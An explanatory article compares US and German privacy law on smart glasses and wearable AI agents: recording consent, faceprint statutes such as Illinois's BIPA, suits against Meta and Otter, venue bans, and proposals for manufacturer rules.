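American law treats sound more strictly than pictures. The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a conversation with a device unless one party to the conversation agrees. A person who records their own conversation counts as that party, so federal law allows most secret recordings between friends. About a dozen states require everyone's agreement. California, for example, forbids recording a "confidential" conversation without everyone's consent and lets the injured person claim $5,000 for each violation.

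The federal one-party consent rule does not let a wearer record a conversation between strangers unless one of them agrees. If the glasses pick up a woman on the phone at the next café table, the wearer is not a party to the call, and neither she nor the person she is calling has consented. The wearer's defence would be that the law protects only speech that the speaker could justifiably expect nobody to intercept. A court would look at how far her voice carried. Because she was speaking quietly, it may well find that she could expect neighbours to overhear her without expecting anyone to transcribe her words.

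Intent also matters. A wearer who starts an open session to get help with a recipe doesn't mean to record the next table. The law's drafters in 1968 had no reason to consider whether someone who knowingly wears an always-on microphone intends to capture everything within range.

A company that receives the sound may count as an uninvited listener. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, a class action filed in California in 2025, a man who had no account with the transcription company Otter alleges that its software recorded an online meeting he attended and that the company used the recording to train its AI. Courts in California disagree about such services. Some treat the software as the user's tool, like a tape recorder, rather than as a third party. Others treat the company as a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), which concerned an AI system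 that listened to customer service calls, a federal judge took the second view and let the case proceed. Pendants raise the same question, and a company that trains on the recordings is in a weaker legal position than one that only returns a transcript.

Washington State's law allows a kind of notice similar to the one European regulators want. Recording a private conversation requires everyone's consent, but a person can obtain it by announcing to the others that recording is about to start, as long as the announcement is also recorded. Manufacturers could build this in by having the glasses say "recording" aloud. That would work in a meeting or at a table with a friend, but not on the street.

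### Silent video and faceprints

No comparable statute covers video without sound, and American tort law generally gives people no claim against someone who photographs them on a public street. But federal and state voyeurism laws prohibit secretly filming people's private parts or filming them in places such as changing rooms. In *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), New York's highest court held that watching someone in public can become unlawful if it is overzealous, as when an investigator follows a man into a bank to see the denomination of the notes he withdraws. An agent comes close to this if it records what a stranger types on a phone, but not if it just films the room.

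California gives workers somewhat better protection. In *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a reporter took a job at a telephone psychic service and filmed a colleague with a camera hidden in a hat. The state's Supreme Court held that the colleague could sue even though other coworkers could overhear him, because expecting to be overheard by some people does not mean accepting a secret recording. The barista could use this argument for a conversation in the staff room, but it is weaker at the counter, since the court stressed that the general public had no access to the workplace.

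Some states have additional rules for software that computes faceprints. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private organisation or person to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint. People can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. Since 2024, each person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same company using the same method. A company that negligently made faceprints of 100,000 bystanders in Illinois could still owe up to $100 million. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and in 2024 Meta settled a case there over Facebook's face recognition for $1.4 billion.

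Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, sued under the Illinois law because his friends had uploaded photos of him and Facebook had computed a faceprint of him to compare with those of its users. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law can protect non-users, but Zellmer lost because the faceprints of non-users could not identify anyone and the company did not keep them.

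The legality of face recognition in glasses depends largely on that distinction. A feature that measured the barista's face, found no match among the wearer's friends and deleted the measurements might be lawful on the *Zellmer* reasoning. But the software that WIRED found in Meta's app provided for storing unrecognised faces for later processing, and a stored faceprint that can identify the barista on the next visit looks much more like the data the act regulates. The wearer is also at legal risk, because the act's definition of a private entity includes individuals and a customer is unlikely to get a written release from a barista.

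Elsewhere, about 20 states have general consumer privacy laws, which usually let people see or delete their data and opt out of certain uses. These laws seldom require companies to get a bystander's consent before collecting their data. The new neural data statutes protect only the person whose nervous system the device measures.

### Bartone v. Meta

Buyers brought the main American case about the glasses. In *Bartone v. Meta*, filed in federal court in March 2026 after the reports about contractors in Nairobi, customers accuse Meta of advertising the glasses as private without telling them that strangers might watch the footage. Consumer protection law fits this complaint well because a buyer who relied on Meta's promise can claim that it was false.

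Consumer-protection law fits bystanders badly because they never saw an advertisement or bought anything. The lawyers for the bystanders in the amended complaint will presumably have to show that Meta itself intruded on their clients' privacy or broke a recording law through a picture the wearer chose to take. They can point to Meta's use of contractors, since a person may accept that a stranger's glasses will film them in a living room and still reasonably not expect a worker on another continent to label the recording. If a court accepts this, the company's later use of a recording could be unlawful even if making the recording was lawful, which would be the nearest American equivalent of the EDPB's position on new purposes.

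### The café under both systems

The table applies these rules to the café. Germany represents the EU because its disputes are the most developed, and it has its own criminal law on recording private speech.

| What happens | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer takes a photo of the cake with the barista in view and keeps it | Exempt on Noerr's reading, usually unlawful on Hamburg's | Lawful |
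| The wearer posts the photo on a public account | The wearer is a controller and needs a legal ground | Lawful, unless someone uses it in advertising |
| The wearer asks Meta AI about the cake | Meta is a controller and owes the barista information and a legal ground | Meta needs no prior consent, except in some states if it makes a faceprint |
| Meta trains a model on the picture | Very hard to justify, and on Hamburg's view the wearer is jointly responsible | No general ban, but Meta must keep its own promises |
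| The wearer secretly records the friend across the table | A crime if the conversation was private | Lawful in most states, but not if the state requires everyone's consent |
| The glasses record the stranger's phone call | Possibly a crime, depending on how easily others could hear | Possibly a crime everywhere, because neither caller agreed |

German and American law differ most over the barista. In Germany the barista has rights against Meta, and perhaps against the customer, each time the customer asks a question about the counter. In most American states the barista has a claim only if the software measures their face or the company breaks a promise. The two women in the café are better protected in both countries, because both protect private speech. In an American state with one-party consent, the stranger at the next table has a stronger claim than the friend who is confiding in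 the wearer. That makes sense when someone secretly records a threat, which is one reason such rules exist, but it is odd when an agent remembers every conversation its wearer has.

Legal rights may still be worth little. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid told Soares that the first hurdle is knowing that someone has filmed you. The barista in Hamburg who never notices the glasses is in practice no better off than one in Ohio, except that European rules let a regulator inspect Meta or order changes without waiting for a complaint.

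### House rules in courts, cinemas and pubs

The owner of a place can avoid most of these questions by banning the glasses. Courts have the strongest grounds for a ban. Many already prohibit cameras to protect witnesses and jurors, and the glasses make that rule harder to enforce. Xpert.Digital lists bans in New York courtrooms, American universities and Bavarian swimming pools. In September, Hamburg's parliament called for banning the glasses on the city's public transport and in its pools. In November, the Dutch data protection authority examined six models, advised people not to buy camera glasses for general use for now, and urged venue owners to ban them in their house rules.

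Recording a film in a cinema has been a federal crime in the United States since 2005. That law protects films, so it doesn't help other customers whom the glasses record in the foyer. A pub owner needs no special law to refuse entry to people wearing the glasses, or to ask them to leave if they won't take them off, as the Seattle bar did with Google Glass in 2013.

A house rule against filming protects people who never notice the glasses, without requiring them to do anything. Each venue can also decide for itself, so a tourist café can allow filming and a clinic can forbid it. But staff can't easily spot the current models, and a customer who breaks the rule usually commits an offence only by refusing to leave.

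Bans are hardest on people who depend on the glasses. American disability law requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies, so a café that bans them would probably have to consider an exception for a blind customer unless it had a serious reason not to. The café could still forbid that customer to save or share pictures.

### Existing law or new rules

Those who favor relying on existing law argue that wearables only put a familiar device, the camera, in a new position. Ellysse Dick made this case early in *How to Address Privacy Questions Raised by the Expansion of Augmented Reality in Public Spaces* (2020), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. She argued that phones and other connected devices already raise many of the same concerns, so lawmakers should build on the rules they have. Bitkom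 argues similarly that phones, headphones, cars and household robots contain the same sensors. Noerr notes that German regulators once insisted on blurring houses in Google Street View and that Hamburg's authority has since ended automatic blurring.

Voyeurism, stalking and secretly recording private speech are already crimes in many countries, and prosecutors use those laws. In September 2026 the Paris prosecutors announced several investigations into the filming of women in the street without their consent, according to SmarterArticles. A rule written for glasses would soon miss pendants, earphones with cameras and newer devices. It might also burden blind users most, because they have the fewest alternatives.

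The Street View comparison is less convincing, because Street View photographs house fronts, while a wearable agent can record conversations, identify passers-by and log when somebody came to work. Existing law also mostly takes effect after a bystander complains, so the bystander has to know about the recording. UODO, the Polish data protection authority, reminds wearers that they are legally responsible if they collect other people's data unlawfully. That is sensible advice, but it won't help if the wearer doesn't read it, and the person filmed can't hold the wearer responsible without knowing who they are.

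People who want new rules mostly want them to bind the manufacturer. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, expressed the concern in the title of its letter, *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*. HateAid's proposal would require recognisable frames and tamper-resistant signals, which the EDPB can only recommend. Such a rule would apply to every pair before it is sold, and an inspector could check compliance without having to find a victim. It could also require a signal whenever a picture leaves the glasses, including when a wearer asks the assistant a question, which the light doesn't cover. Lawmakers could apply the rule to any wearable device with a camera or microphone, which would partly answer the objection that the rules will go out of date.

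Federal appeals courts in the United States have recognised a constitutional right to film police officers at work, so a general ban on filming in public would probably fail there. A duty to give notice is more likely to survive a court challenge. In January 2025, in *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*, a federal appeals court upheld an Oregon law that forbids people to record most face-to-face conversations without telling the others. The judges accepted that the state may protect people from having their words recorded without their knowledge. Oregon's law makes exceptions, including one for openly recording the police, and a rule for glasses would need a similar exception for someone collecting evidence against a violent partner.

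In Europe, enforcement may matter more than new rules on using footage to train AI. The law there already makes it very hard to justify training on bystanders, but it is unclear whether a regulator will stop Meta from doing it before lawmakers relax the rules. In the United States, new rules may matter most, because in most states a company that tells its customers the truth can train on a bystander's picture without telling the bystander.
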